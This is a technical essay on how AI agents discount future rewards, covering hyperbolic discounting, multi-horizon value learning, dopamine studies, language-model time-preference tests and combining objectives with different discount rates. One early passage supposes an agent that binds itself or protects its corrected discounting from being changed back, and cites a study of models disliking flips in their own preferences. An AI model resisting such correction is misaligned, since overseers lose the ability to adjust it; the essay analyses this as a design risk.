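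D(t) = σ²ᵤ/(σ²ᵤ + σ²ₑt) = 1/(1 + kt), with k = σ²ₑ/σ²ᵤ

where σ²ᵤ is how much outcomes of this kind vary and σ²ₑ is the variance that each day of delay adds to the error. Again the result is a hyperbola.

This decision-maker shows preference reversals because its forecasts get sharper as the rewards approach. But it does not want to commit to its earlier choice, since the later one rests on better information. The account also implies that better forecasters should look more patient. An AI agent might show the same effect. If its value estimates get noisier for more distant rewards and it properly shrinks them towards an average, it will act impatiently even at γ = 1. A designer who then adds a discount for uncertainty would be counting the same uncertainty twice.

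### Would an AI agent bind itself?

An agent that always discounts hyperbolically from the present, and can predict its own later choices, has a reason to bind itself. It could use an outside constraint, such as the reviewer, or modify its own discounting.

By the agent's present standards, its best change is to freeze today's weights rather than switch to exponential discounting. This meets the general condition for time consistency that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter gave in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011): the weights an agent uses later must be proportional to the ones it used at the start. An agent that froze a hyperbola would become more patient with age. At launch, a six-day wait would reduce a reward's value by 60%. On day 30, the same wait would reduce it by 15%, as it does for Sozou's updating agent. Tests at launch would therefore be a poor guide to the agent's later trade-offs.

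If the billing agent locks itself out of shipping a shortcut next month, the lock could also stop the company from ordering one in an emergency. An agent that has just corrected its own discounting also has a reason to keep anyone from changing it back. Making the agent time-consistent from the start removes this motive, but the agent might have other reasons to protect its goals.

There is little evidence on whether current models care about reversals in their own preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to compare outcomes, including futures in which one of the model's own preferences had flipped. Larger models tended to rate the serious flips as more undesirable. These were hypothetical questions about changed values, and the paper states that the results don't show models actively resisting changes. A model giving something up to prevent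 a predictable lapse would be much stronger and more direct evidence.

### Should designers copy the human curve?

Hyperbolic discounting is attractive mainly because it gives distant outcomes more weight. At k = 0.25, a fault that surfaces after 180 days keeps about 2% of its weight. Under the exponential curve from the table, which matches the hyperbolic curve at six days, it keeps about a trillionth. But an exponential curve with γ closer to 1 also gives distant outcomes more weight, and it does not cause preference reversals.

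Schultheis and colleagues prove that under the plain hyperbolic discount function, 1/(1 + kt), a steady positive reward that goes on forever has infinite value, so a continuing task needs a discount curve that falls faster. With non-exponential discounting, the best action can also depend on how much time has passed, so the agent must track elapsed time as well as its situation.

A stronger objection is that the human curve may reflect human circumstances. If it comes from uncertainty about risks, the designer should model the billing agent's own risks, which are different, and let the agent update its estimates. If it comes from poor foresight, copying it may give the agent a weakness it would not otherwise have. Someone who wants the agent to respect a user's time preferences still has to choose between the user's plans and the user's impulses. Designers can build a hyperbolic curve from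 several ordinary learners, and they can produce reversals by accident when they merge objectives with different discount rates, but neither is a reason to want reversals.

### Time preferences in language models

Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up hyperbolic discounting without anyone intending it. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a curve to the choices to find the amount that the model treated as equal to $1,000 now. Dividing $1,000 by that amount gives the discount. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a hyperbola fitted these discounts closely, while an exponential fitted badly. The hyperbolic fit improved with capability among the models whose answers were consistent enough to give a curve, but the researchers left out the rest. They also read the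 hyperbolic shape as a sign that models place considerable weight on the future, which doesn't follow without knowing k, the parameter that sets how steeply the curve falls.

*EconEvals* (2025) includes a newer and more detailed test, with data up to January 2026. Sixteen models chose for a user between $100 now and a slightly larger amount later. Each question ran 20 times, with the order of the options switched in half the runs. *EconEvals* reports the annual interest rates that best match the choices. The rate is the same at every delay for an exponential discounter and falls with delay for a hyperbolic one.

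| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus discount almost exponentially, which is evidence against a general trend towards hyperbolic discounting as models improve. GPT-4o's discount rate halves after the first month and then stays flat, so Laibson's model describes it better than a hyperbola does. Gemini 3 Pro Preview looks the most human, but it may simply be applying an interest rate of 11% plus a flat charge of about a dollar for the nuisance of waiting, which would roughly reproduce its first three figures. In one run it turned down $105 in a month, partly because avoiding the trouble of keeping track of the payment was worth more than $5.

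Answers in this test were fairly stable. Adding one of 36 names for the user had no significant effect on the implied rate, though a name is a very mild change to a prompt. Newer models also chose more consistently.

Results from other tests were much less orderly. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models from 2023 and 2024 a preference-reversal problem 100 times each. GPT-4 never reversed, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always did, and Llama 3 70B did in 93% of runs. Because this is a textbook problem, some of the models may have been repeating the known human answer. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices didn't even respond in an orderly way to longer delays and bigger premiums.

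Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, show that a questionnaire can mislead. On Kirby's questionnaire, two small Qwen models and the Gemini and Claude models tested had a discount rate k of 0.0016 to 0.0025, which made them five to eight times more patient than Kirby's control group. The researchers then searched for the exact amount at which each Qwen model would switch to the later reward. The smaller model's median k rose to 0.018, with values as high as 0.66 on single questions. The larger model had no switching point on 19 of the 27 questions. When the smaller model had to explain its reasoning first, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, giving as its reason that it could use the money immediately.

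In another test, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. With no deadline stated, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% of the time when it was listed first, so it favored the second option more than the later one. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose the ten-year option in either order.

Stating a deadline helped a lot. When the money had to arrive within one, two or five years, only the six-month option qualified, and all three of these models chose it every time. The small Qwen model that the researchers studied most closely was right only about half the time, because it usually took whichever option came first. The researchers then tried a more direct method on that model. They added a pattern to its internal activity as it ran, which raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4-fold.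 Adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse.

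## Learning values at several time horizons at once

TD learning computes the value of one state from the value of the next, so it needs a fixed discount factor γ. Hyperbolic discounting has no fixed γ, because an extra step of delay matters less the further away the reward is. An agent can get around this by learning several ordinary value functions from the same experience, each with its own γ, and combining them when it acts. The extra value functions have other uses. Dopamine neurons in mice and rats also appear to work at different horizons.

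### Building a hyperbola from exponentials

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, simulated an agent made of many "micro-agents". Each micro-agent has a random γ between 0 and 1, stores its own value for every state, and makes the usual TD update with its γ after each step.

To choose an action, the agent adds up the values that the micro-agents give each option and favours options with higher totals. Its overall discount curve is therefore the average of theirs. With an even spread of γ, a reward t steps away gets the weight

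∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

which is a hyperbola with k = 1. In a simulated version of Mazur's pigeon experiment, the agent behaved as a hyperbolic discounter should. A larger share of short-sighted micro-agents made the overall curve steeper.

Each micro-agent needs to keep its own values, because sharing them would return the agent to exponential discounting. With separate values, a reward of 1 at the end of a ten-step chain has an average weight of 1/11, or about 0.09, at the start. If all the micro-agents read and updated one shared table, each step would multiply the value by the average γ of 0.5, shrinking it to about 0.001 over ten steps. A single learner that applies the hyperbolic formula afresh at every step also ends up discounting exponentially.

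An even spread gives only k = 1. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, get other hyperbolas by weighting the value functions unequally:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1)

These weights are the belief about an unknown hazard rate in Sozou's model, rewritten with γ = e^(−λ). In practice, an agent replaces the integral with a sum over a few discount factors. The sum requires every value function to describe the same policy. In Q-learning, each learner normally computes its values as if later actions will be chosen to maximize return under its own γ, so the agent may be adding up the values of different policies.

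Fedus and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem in which the agent picks one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, and each attempt has a hidden per-step risk of dying. The combined values matched the paths' true values almost exactly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, while the best single γ had an error of 0.57. But a single γ of 0.975 still picked the right path. When the risks came from a different distribution than the one used to set the weights, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.235 for the hyperbola and 0.266 for γ = 0.975. The approximation also needs some very long horizons, since lowering the largest γ from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the error from 0.002 to 0.233.

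They then added ten value functions to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games, and had it act on the hyperbolic sum. This version beat the original on 14 of 19 games. A second version learned the same ten value functions but acted on only one of them, and it did nearly as well, so most of the gain came from learning the extra values rather than from acting on the hyperbolic sum. Researchers call this kind of extra prediction an auxiliary task. The value functions share most of one neural network and differ only in a small output layer, so what the network learns for one horizon is available to the others.

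Across all 60 games, with three training runs each, the second version scored higher than Rainbow in 39 and lower in 18. It scored about 65,000 on *Seaquest*, compared with Rainbow's 12,000, but only about 900 on *Private Eye*, compared with Rainbow's 22,000. One source of trouble was the way Rainbow selects experiences to replay, which favors those with the largest TD errors. Ten value functions produce ten errors for each experience, and averaging them seems to have worked poorly. Early results were better when the agent used only the error at the longest horizon.

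A designer can get most of the benefit by having the agent learn at ten horizons but act on a single γ. This keeps the agent time-consistent, whereas acting on a hyperbolic sum leads to preference reversals.

### Learning the differences between horizons

In those agents, learning at one horizon helps learning at another only through the shared network. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) builds the long-horizon value directly on the short-horizon ones. The billing agent's shortcut, which earns 1 immediately and −10 a step later, is worth 1 at γ = 0, −4 at γ = 0.5 and −8 at γ = 0.9. The method stores the value at the shortest horizon and the differences between values at neighbouring horizons, which here are 1, −5 and −4. These add up to −8, the value at the longest horizon.

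Each difference, W, has its own version of Bellman's equation. On average,

W_z(s) = (γ_z − γ_{z−1})V_{z−1}(s′) + γ_z W_z(s′)

where z numbers the horizons from short to long and V_{z−1} is the value at the next shorter one. Learning W_z is thus an ordinary TD problem in which a fraction of the next state's shorter-horizon value takes the place of the reward. In the example, the last difference is (0.9 − 0.5) × (−10) = −4. If each horizon is twice as long as the one before, seven or eight parts are enough to cover a hundred steps.

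Splitting the value into parts for different time horizons helps because each part can have its own settings. Romoff and colleagues prove that in a simple linear case where every part has the same settings, the parts always add up to exactly what ordinary TD would have learned. With different settings, a short-horizon part can learn quickly from a few steps of real reward, which keeps noise down. But any error in the short-horizon values feeds into all the longer ones.

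The results on nine difficult Atari games fit this trade-off. The method did significantly better than the standard one on several games where rewards come often, such as *Hero*, where the score rose from about 21,000 to 29,000. It did worse on the two games with the rarest rewards. On *Zaxxon*, the standard agent scored about 7,400, while one version of the new agent scored about 400 and another about 3,300. Lengthening the shortest horizon brought scores on these two games back to the standard level. When rewards are this rare, there is usually none within a short horizon to predict, so short-horizon values are of little help in learning longer-horizon ones.

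The parts also let a designer see when an agent predicts trouble. In a recorded game, the long-horizon part began to fall well before the agent lost a life, while the short-horizon part followed immediate events. If the billing agent's short-horizon part were positive and its long-horizon part strongly negative, a person would have good reason to look at the patch before it ships.

### Separating the size of a reward from its timing

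A single value can't distinguish a small reward that is coming soon from a large one that is far away. Here are three possible rewards and their values at three discount factors:

| Reward | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 2 steps | 3.6 | 8.1 | 9.8 |
| 20 in 2 steps | 7.2 | 16.2 | 19.6 |
| 66.6 in 20 steps | 0.002 | 8.1 | 54.5 |

The rewards of 10 and 66.6 have the same value at γ = 0.9 but different values in the other columns. Doubling a reward doubles all its values and leaves their ratios unchanged, so the ratios depend only on timing. For a reward t steps away, the ratio of its value at γ = 0.9 to its value at γ = 0.6 is (0.9/0.6)ᵗ = 1.5ᵗ. In the first row this ratio is 8.1/3.6 = 2.25 = 1.5², so the reward is two steps away and its size is 8.1/0.9² = 10.

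An agent needs more discount factors to work out several rewards at different times. Each value is a weighted sum of the rewards expected at each future step, and each discount factor gives a different set of weights, so with enough of them the agent can solve for the rewards. In practice the calculation is fragile, because the distant reward in the table adds only 0.002 to the value at γ = 0.6, and a tiny error in that value would make the answer wrong.

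Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tested how much this information helps a simulated agent. The agent moves along a track of 15 states with one main reward, whose size or position can change between episodes. It first uses TD learning to learn the value of the starting cue at discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. A separate neural network, the decoder, then produces an answer from the three values. Comparison agents used only one or two different discount factors, repeated to give three values, so that every decoder had the same number of inputs.

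One of the four tasks was to report when the reward would come, whatever its size. Another was to report the cue's value under hyperbolic discounting, which agents with a single γ couldn't do reliably. A third was to report the reward's timing before the values were fully learned. This is possible because values keep their ratios when they have all moved the same fraction of the way from zero to their final levels. In the table's first row, the half-learned values 1.8 and 4.05 still have a ratio of 2.25. This works only if the value functions start from similar baselines and learn at similar rates.

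The last task was to estimate the cue's true value after a single pass along a track with small random rewards at every step. If the main reward is near, a short-sighted value is more accurate, because a far-sighted one includes a lot of noise from beyond the reward. If the main reward is far away, only the far-sighted value includes it. The best estimate therefore requires working out roughly where the reward is and then using the horizon suited to that distance.

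Indiana University researchers are developing agents that directly store a timeline of expected reward, with finer detail for the near future than for the distant future. Such an agent can adjust to a new deadline without relearning the task. It chooses a small reward nearby when little time is left and a larger one further off when there is more time. If the billing agent's contract ended in March instead of June, it could leave everything after March out of the sum. But the timeline describes the rewards expected from the agent's existing behaviour, so finding a good plan for the new deadline might still require new learning.

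### Dopamine neurons with different horizons

Masset and colleagues also looked for this kind of learning in mice. Each of four odours signalled that water would arrive after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The researchers recorded the responses of 50 dopamine neurons to each odour. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while in others the response declined gradually as the delay grew. An exponential curve fitted the responses of individual neurons better than a hyperbola, and the discount factors averaged 0.56 per second with a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward 3.75 seconds away would keep about 2% of its full weight in a neuron one standard deviation below the average, and 38% in a neuron one standard deviation above it.

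Using these discount factors, the researchers could infer from the neurons' responses how long a delay each odour signalled. They did this on trials they hadn't used to estimate the discount factors. For every delay except the shortest, the spread of discount factors gave better predictions than a single average one.

The mice also travelled down a virtual corridor towards a reward. The reward's value rises as it gets closer, and the TD error depends on whether that rise outpaces discounting. If value grows by 25% per step, a neuron with γ = 0.8 should show no error, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. At γ = 0.9 the error is positive and grows with the value, while at γ = 0.6 it is negative and becomes more so. The recordings contained both upward and downward ramps. The discount factors inferred from them averaged 0.42 per second, and for the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the two estimates of the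 discount factor had a rank correlation of 0.45. A neuron's horizon therefore seems to depend partly on the neuron itself and not only on the task, although the correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The corridor data don't show whether each neuron helps to train a separate value function, because the ramps can be explained equally by a model in which all the neurons share one value function and by a model with separate ones. The difference is crucial for an agent, since Kurth-Nelson and Redish's micro-agents lost their hyperbolic discounting when they shared their values.

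In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured dopamine release in three parts of the striatum, the main target of dopamine neurons, while rats heard tones that signalled food after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. Discounting was fastest in the dorsolateral striatum, which helps control quick movements, and slowest in the ventral striatum, which helps keep animals working for delayed rewards. The order was the same whether they fitted exponential or hyperbolic curves.

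Mohebi and colleagues also found a drawback of long horizons. In another experiment, different tones signalled a 75%, 25% or 0% chance of food. Dopamine in the ventral striatum took a long time to respond differently to each tone, and after 15 days it still rose at the tone that never brought food. They suggest this is because a long horizon includes several later trials, which bring food whichever tone has just played. The tone therefore makes little difference to the total food expected, so its effect is hard to learn. A simulated network with time constants of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds reproduced the pattern. A billing agent with only a long horizon could have the same difficulty learning what a single edit does.

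Discount factors alone can't separate the size of a reward from its probability. A guaranteed reward of 10 and an even chance of 20 or nothing have the same average, so they have the same value at every discount factor γ. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) found that neurons in mice differ not only in their discount factors but also in how they respond to reward size, and that some react more to good surprises than to bad ones. These additional differences could provide the missing information about size and probability.

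Suppose one learner gives positive errors three times the weight of negative ones. If a reward is equally likely to be 20 or nothing, this learner's estimate settles at 15, where the weighted errors balance. A learner with the opposite bias settles at 5. If the reward is always 10, both settle at 10, so a gap between their estimates shows that the reward varies. Sousa and colleagues used 450 milliseconds of neural activity after a cue to reconstruct a map of how likely rewards of different sizes were at different times.

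This experiment raises some doubt about how fixed a neuron's horizon is. When Sousa and colleagues removed the longest delay from the task, discount factors fell, as if the neurons had adjusted to rewards coming sooner. The evidence is weak (p = 0.04, from 43 neurons in six mice), and removing the shortest delay had no clear effect. The result is compatible with the 0.45 correlation if the horizons shift together while the neurons roughly keep their order.

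### Choosing among the horizons

The recordings from brains only partly support building agents that learn at several horizons. They suggest that parallel exponential learners are workable and that evolution may have produced something similar, but they don't show how an animal gets from a set of values to a decision. In Masset and colleagues' simulations, the values are only inputs to a decoder, and the researchers trained a new decoder for each task by rewarding it for correct answers. A designer who copied this arrangement would still have to specify the decoder's objective.

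The evidence linking these neurons to the animals' behaviour is also mixed. Masset and colleagues found no correlation between a neuron's discount factor and how the mouse's licking varied with delay, but Sousa and colleagues found that the reward times they decoded from neurons tracked when mice began to lick. Mohebi and colleagues say they don't address how the brain arbitrates between its predictions. All of these delays are in seconds, so the recordings provide no direct evidence about an agent whose mistakes surface after months.

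A designer could supply the rule as a preference. Sousa (2024), in *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, simulates a mouse choosing between patches of food. The mouse multiplies its map of reward times and sizes by a function that reflects its hunger and the time left before dawn. When either changes, the mouse can switch patches without relearning the map, but the experimenter supplies the function.

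Samiei and colleagues try to learn the rule instead. Their agent keeps a Q function for each discount factor, and a small "gating network" turns the current state into a weight for each of them. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted average, Q_mix. To train the weights, it compares Q_mix with the next reward plus the next state's Q_mix, with no discount at all. If δ is the gap between the two and α the learning rate, the network's score for horizon i changes by

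αδwᵢ(Qᵢ − Q_mix)

where wᵢ is the horizon's present weight. Say that a short horizon gives an action a value of 8 and a long one gives it 20, with equal weights, so that Q_mix is 14. The undiscounted target turns out to be 17, so δ = 3. With α = 0.01, the long horizon's score rises by 0.09 and the short one's falls by 0.09. The weights become about 0.54 and 0.46, which moves Q_mix up to about 14.5.

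The agent faced the foraging, goal-reaching and four-room gridworlds one after another, for 4,000 episodes each. In all ten runs, it collected 36 to 40 of the 40 available points, about as much as agents with the best fixed γ for each task. The weights were less reliable. In goal reaching, two runs favoured horizons outside the good range. In the four rooms, four runs settled on one of the three best discount factors and five favoured poor ones; the paper doesn't account for the remaining run. These differences are only partly visible in the total score because the jackpot alone is worth 36 points. Every run collected it, but the runs were less consistent in collecting the small rewards worth the other 4.

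The theory also has a problem. The paper proves that the gating network will find the best horizon if, among other things, the horizon that earns the most reward also has the smallest undiscounted error. But a learner with γ = 1 that has finished learning satisfies the undiscounted equation exactly, so its error is zero. If the set includes such a learner, the rule should give it all the weight, yet γ = 1 wasn't the best setting in any of the three gridworlds. The mixer can favour shorter horizons only because the learned values are imperfect. They must be imperfect here because the agent's stored state records its position and direction but not which rewards it has already collected.

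The experimenters also helped the agent each time the task switched. They reset its exploration rate, so that it went back to trying random actions, and gave it a learning rate chosen for the new task, from 0.001 for foraging to 0.1 for goal reaching. A billing agent whose work gradually shifted from urgent fixes to long-term maintenance would have to detect the change itself.

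## Combining objectives that discount at different rates

An agent often has several objectives, and each may have its own discount factor γ. A support team might want the billing agent to close bugs today and care little about those it closes next month, while the finance department cares almost as much about next month's invoices as about today's. If the agent values every plan once with each department's γ and adds the results, its preferences will be time-inconsistent, even though each department's own preferences are time-consistent.

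### The procrastinating agent

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which an agent either works or plays each day. A day of play adds a reward of 0.5 to a play objective with γ = 0.5, and a day of work adds a reward of 0.3 to a work objective with γ = 0.9.

| Plan | Play value | Work value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
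| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But an agent that re-plans every day faces the same table each time, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Nothing the agent does today changes its options tomorrow, so we can compare play and work separately for each day. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. The agent currently values play tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it plans to work. When tomorrow comes, play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so it plays instead. Hyperbolic discounting produces the same reversal in a naive planner, but both objectives here discount exponentially. For the billing agent, play corresponds to a shortcut and work to a proper repair.

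### Why no fixed combination works

A cleverer way of combining the objectives might seem to be the answer. Pitis sets out what a reasonable one should satisfy:

- **Rational choice under uncertainty.** The agent can rank all its options without going round in circles. If A is better than B, a coin flip between A and C is better than the same coin flip between B and C (*independence*). If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse (*continuity*).
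- **Dynamic consistency.** The agent's preferences are time-consistent.
- **Pareto indifference.** If two plans are equally good for every objective, the agent has no preference between them.
- **Two technical conditions.** The method has to work for any set of objectives, including conflicting ones with different discount factors, and every objective has to be able to affect the result.

Pitis uses two earlier results to prove that no method satisfies all of these. John Harsanyi showed that if rational choice and Pareto indifference both hold, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the objectives' values (plus a constant), with the same weights in every situation. Dynamic consistency requires the combined value to obey a Bellman equation, so it must have its own discount factor, γ_c.

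Take two plans that start with the same action and differ only from tomorrow. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between the plans for each objective, measured tomorrow. Today's rewards cancel, and there are two ways to calculate the combined difference today:

w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ_c(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

The left side discounts each objective separately before adding them, while the right side discounts their sum. Because the objectives can conflict and the agent can randomise between plans, there is a pair of plans with D₁ = 0 and D₂ ≠ 0. For that pair, the equation reduces to γ₂ = γ_c. Similarly, a pair with D₂ = 0 and D₁ ≠ 0 gives γ₁ = γ_c, so the two objectives must have the same discount factor.

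The equation fails in the example. Working from tomorrow is worse for play by 0.5 and better for work by 0.3 than playing tomorrow and working after that. The left side is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.02, and the right side is γ_c × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.2γ_c, so no positive discount factor γ_c makes them equal.

### Letting the weights shrink

Pitis fixes this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. Both weights start at 1, so after one day of play they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing one more day and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68. The agent therefore works, as it planned to, and the case for work gets stronger every day after that because play's weight shrinks faster than work's.

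The reward is now non-Markovian, meaning it depends on more than the current state and action. For example, a day of play counts for less the longer the agent has been running. The past affects the weights only through the product of each objective's discount factors so far. The agent can store that product as one number per objective, update it with one multiplication per step, and treat it as part of the state, so that ordinary reinforcement learning applies. Keeping a full history instead would be impractical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

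When the discount factors are constant, the agent needs only a clock, which Feinberg and Shwartz use in *Mixed Criteria* to turn this kind of problem into a standard one. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that when an agent without a clock adds up rewards with different discount factors, there may be no near-optimal policy that treats each state the same way every time. With a clock, there is an optimal policy that stops changing after some point, at least with finitely many states and actions. In Pitis's example, it stops changing after the first day.

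The stored numbers have to survive a restart. If the company starts a fresh copy of the billing agent every morning with both weights at 1, every copy will choose the shortcut.

The hyperbolic agent that Fedus and colleagues built for Atari has the same flaw even with only one reward, because it adds up values at several discount factors with fixed weights. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) shrank each weight by its own discount factor γ as the game went on. Their agent beat the fixed-weight version in 39 of 50 games, with a median improvement of 18%, using three runs per game and a fifth of the usual training. A fixed-weight agent that also received the time as an input did considerably worse, so the time input alone doesn't explain the gain. But shrinking the weights this way also gives the longest horizon more and more influence, so some of the improvement may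 come from looking further ahead.

### The first day decides everything

The repaired agent is consistent because it always acts on its first day's preferences, an arrangement economists call a first-period dictatorship. After ten days, the play objective has about 0.3% of the work objective's weight. If the owner decides in the second week that some play would be good, the agent has no reason to change its plan.

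Including the value of every later day in a single sum helps only to a limited extent because, as Pitis points out, if there are infinitely many days and the values are bounded, some finite run of early days still decides the outcome. Ignoring time and choosing the best unchanging policy doesn't work well either. That policy is to work every day, for a value of 3.00, which passes up a first day of play that would not have made the later days any worse.

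He proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which old weights fade. Each objective's weight y changes after every step to

y ← η × y × γ/γ_c + (1 − η) × w

where γ is the objective's own discount factor, w is the weight that current preferences would give it, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. Dividing by γ_c keeps old and new weights on the same scale. At η = 1 this is the full repair, and at η = 0 the agent forgets everything and procrastinates as before.

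Pitis tests this with an owner whose preferences change. Over the first ten days, an objective that rewards occasional play gradually replaces the original play objective. The new objective has γ = 0.9 and gives a reward of 0.5 for a day of play only if the agent hasn't played in the previous nine days. The last column of the table shows the value of each result under the first day's preferences.

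| η | What the agent does | Value on day one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
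| 1.00 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the agent loses almost nothing on the first day and still adopts the new preferences, though only after 50 days of work. The table makes low values of η look better than they are, because the procrastination in this example ends when the taste for daily play disappears. If preferences stayed the same and γ_c were 0.9, the update rule would leave the agent playing forever at any η below 0.6, and the agent would stop after a single day only if η were above 0.9. The old weights therefore have to fade slowly, which means an owner who changes their preferences has to wait for the agent to adopt them.

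### Groups of people with different discount rates

Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1960s, with people in place of objectives. In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) surveyed 2,160 economists about the right discount rate, and their answers varied widely. He showed that even if each person favours a constant rate, the group's effective rate falls over time. Suppose half the group favours 1% a year and the other half 7%. Averaging their weights gives a group rate of 4% at first, about 3% after ten years and about 1% after a hundred. At a hundred years, the impatient half's weight is 0.0009 and the patient half's is 0.37, so the patient half almost entirely determines the group rate. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) describes the long-run result as a dictatorship of the patient.

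A falling discount rate leads to preference reversals if the group recalculates each day. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a couple, Constantine (discount factor γ = 0.5) and Patience (γ = 0.8), who choose by adding their discounted values. They prefer 10 units of enjoyment today to 15 tomorrow, by 20 to 19.5. If both options are a day later, they prefer the 15, by 13.35 to 13. Jackson and Yariv prove that any method of combining preferences that respects unanimous preferences is time-inconsistent unless it follows one person's preferences alone. In their laboratory experiments, people chose on behalf of groups with mixed discount factors. Three quarters showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

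Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that this impossibility depends on an unstated assumption that the group values the future in the same way whatever the date. Without that assumption, a group can be time-consistent with no dictator, as long as each person's weight shrinks by their own discount factor, which is the same rule as Pitis's. Millner and Heal also object that the laboratory participants made each choice only once. The participants' answers show that delaying both options changes how they rank them, but no participant had the chance to abandon a plan.

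Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that a group that respects unanimity can be time-consistent while ignoring its history only if it meets strict conditions, which real preferences are unlikely to satisfy. For the group to discount at a constant rate as well, all its members must discount at that same rate.

Whether the past should count depends on who is affected. Millner and Heal describe twins who inherit a fortune at 60, Ada impatient and Bertha patient. A planner splits the money equally, and ten years later Ada has spent most of her half. A planner who ignores history would then take some of Bertha's savings to make the shares equal again, which most people would find unfair. But if successive generations are deciding how fast to extract a country's oil, those alive today will probably follow their own views rather than their grandparents'. A six-month job for one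 owner is more like the twins' inheritance, so shrinking weights suit it. An agent that serves an organisation for decades is closer to the oil case, where letting old weights fade makes more sense.

### Other rules a designer could use

A designer who doesn't want weights that depend on the past has to give up something else.

| Rule | In the work-and-play example | Axiom it gives up |
|---|---|---|
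| One common discount factor | Use 0.9 for both objectives | Pareto indifference |
| Strict priorities | Work decides, and play only breaks ties | Continuity |
| A limit on an expected value | Play as much as possible while work is worth at least 2.70 | Independence and continuity |
| A threshold on each run's total | Count a run as a success if its total work reaches a set level | Pareto indifference |

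**A common discount factor** makes the agent consistent, but it overrides the objectives' own discount rates. Under the play objective's own γ, a certain day of play tomorrow is worth the same as a 50% chance of one today. If work is unaffected, the agent should have no preference between them, but at a common γ of 0.9 it prefers the certain day tomorrow, by 0.45 to 0.25. The agent also compares work with play in the same way every day, so it always works or always plays, and no choice of weights produces the plan worth 3.20. With equal weights, it always plays. Overriding the original discount factors does no harm if they differed only because they were convenient for learning.

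*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) shows that society can have a common discount rate if the unanimity rule is weakened. The planner must agree with a preference only when everyone in every generation shares it. The planner can then discount exponentially without ignoring anyone, but one who is less patient than the most patient individual will still violate this weaker rule if the horizon is long enough.

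**Strict priorities** get around Pitis's theorem. The agent compares two plans on the most important objective and looks at the next one only if there is a tie. Discounting can shrink the difference between two plans on an objective but can't change which is better, so the ranking stays the same from day to day even if every objective has its own γ. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that such rules give up only continuity. If avoiding a disaster comes first, even a one-in-a-billion risk of it outweighs any gain elsewhere, so there is no gamble at which the agent becomes indifferent. The paper also proves that, with discount factors below 1, there is a fixed, non-random policy that is best from every starting state.

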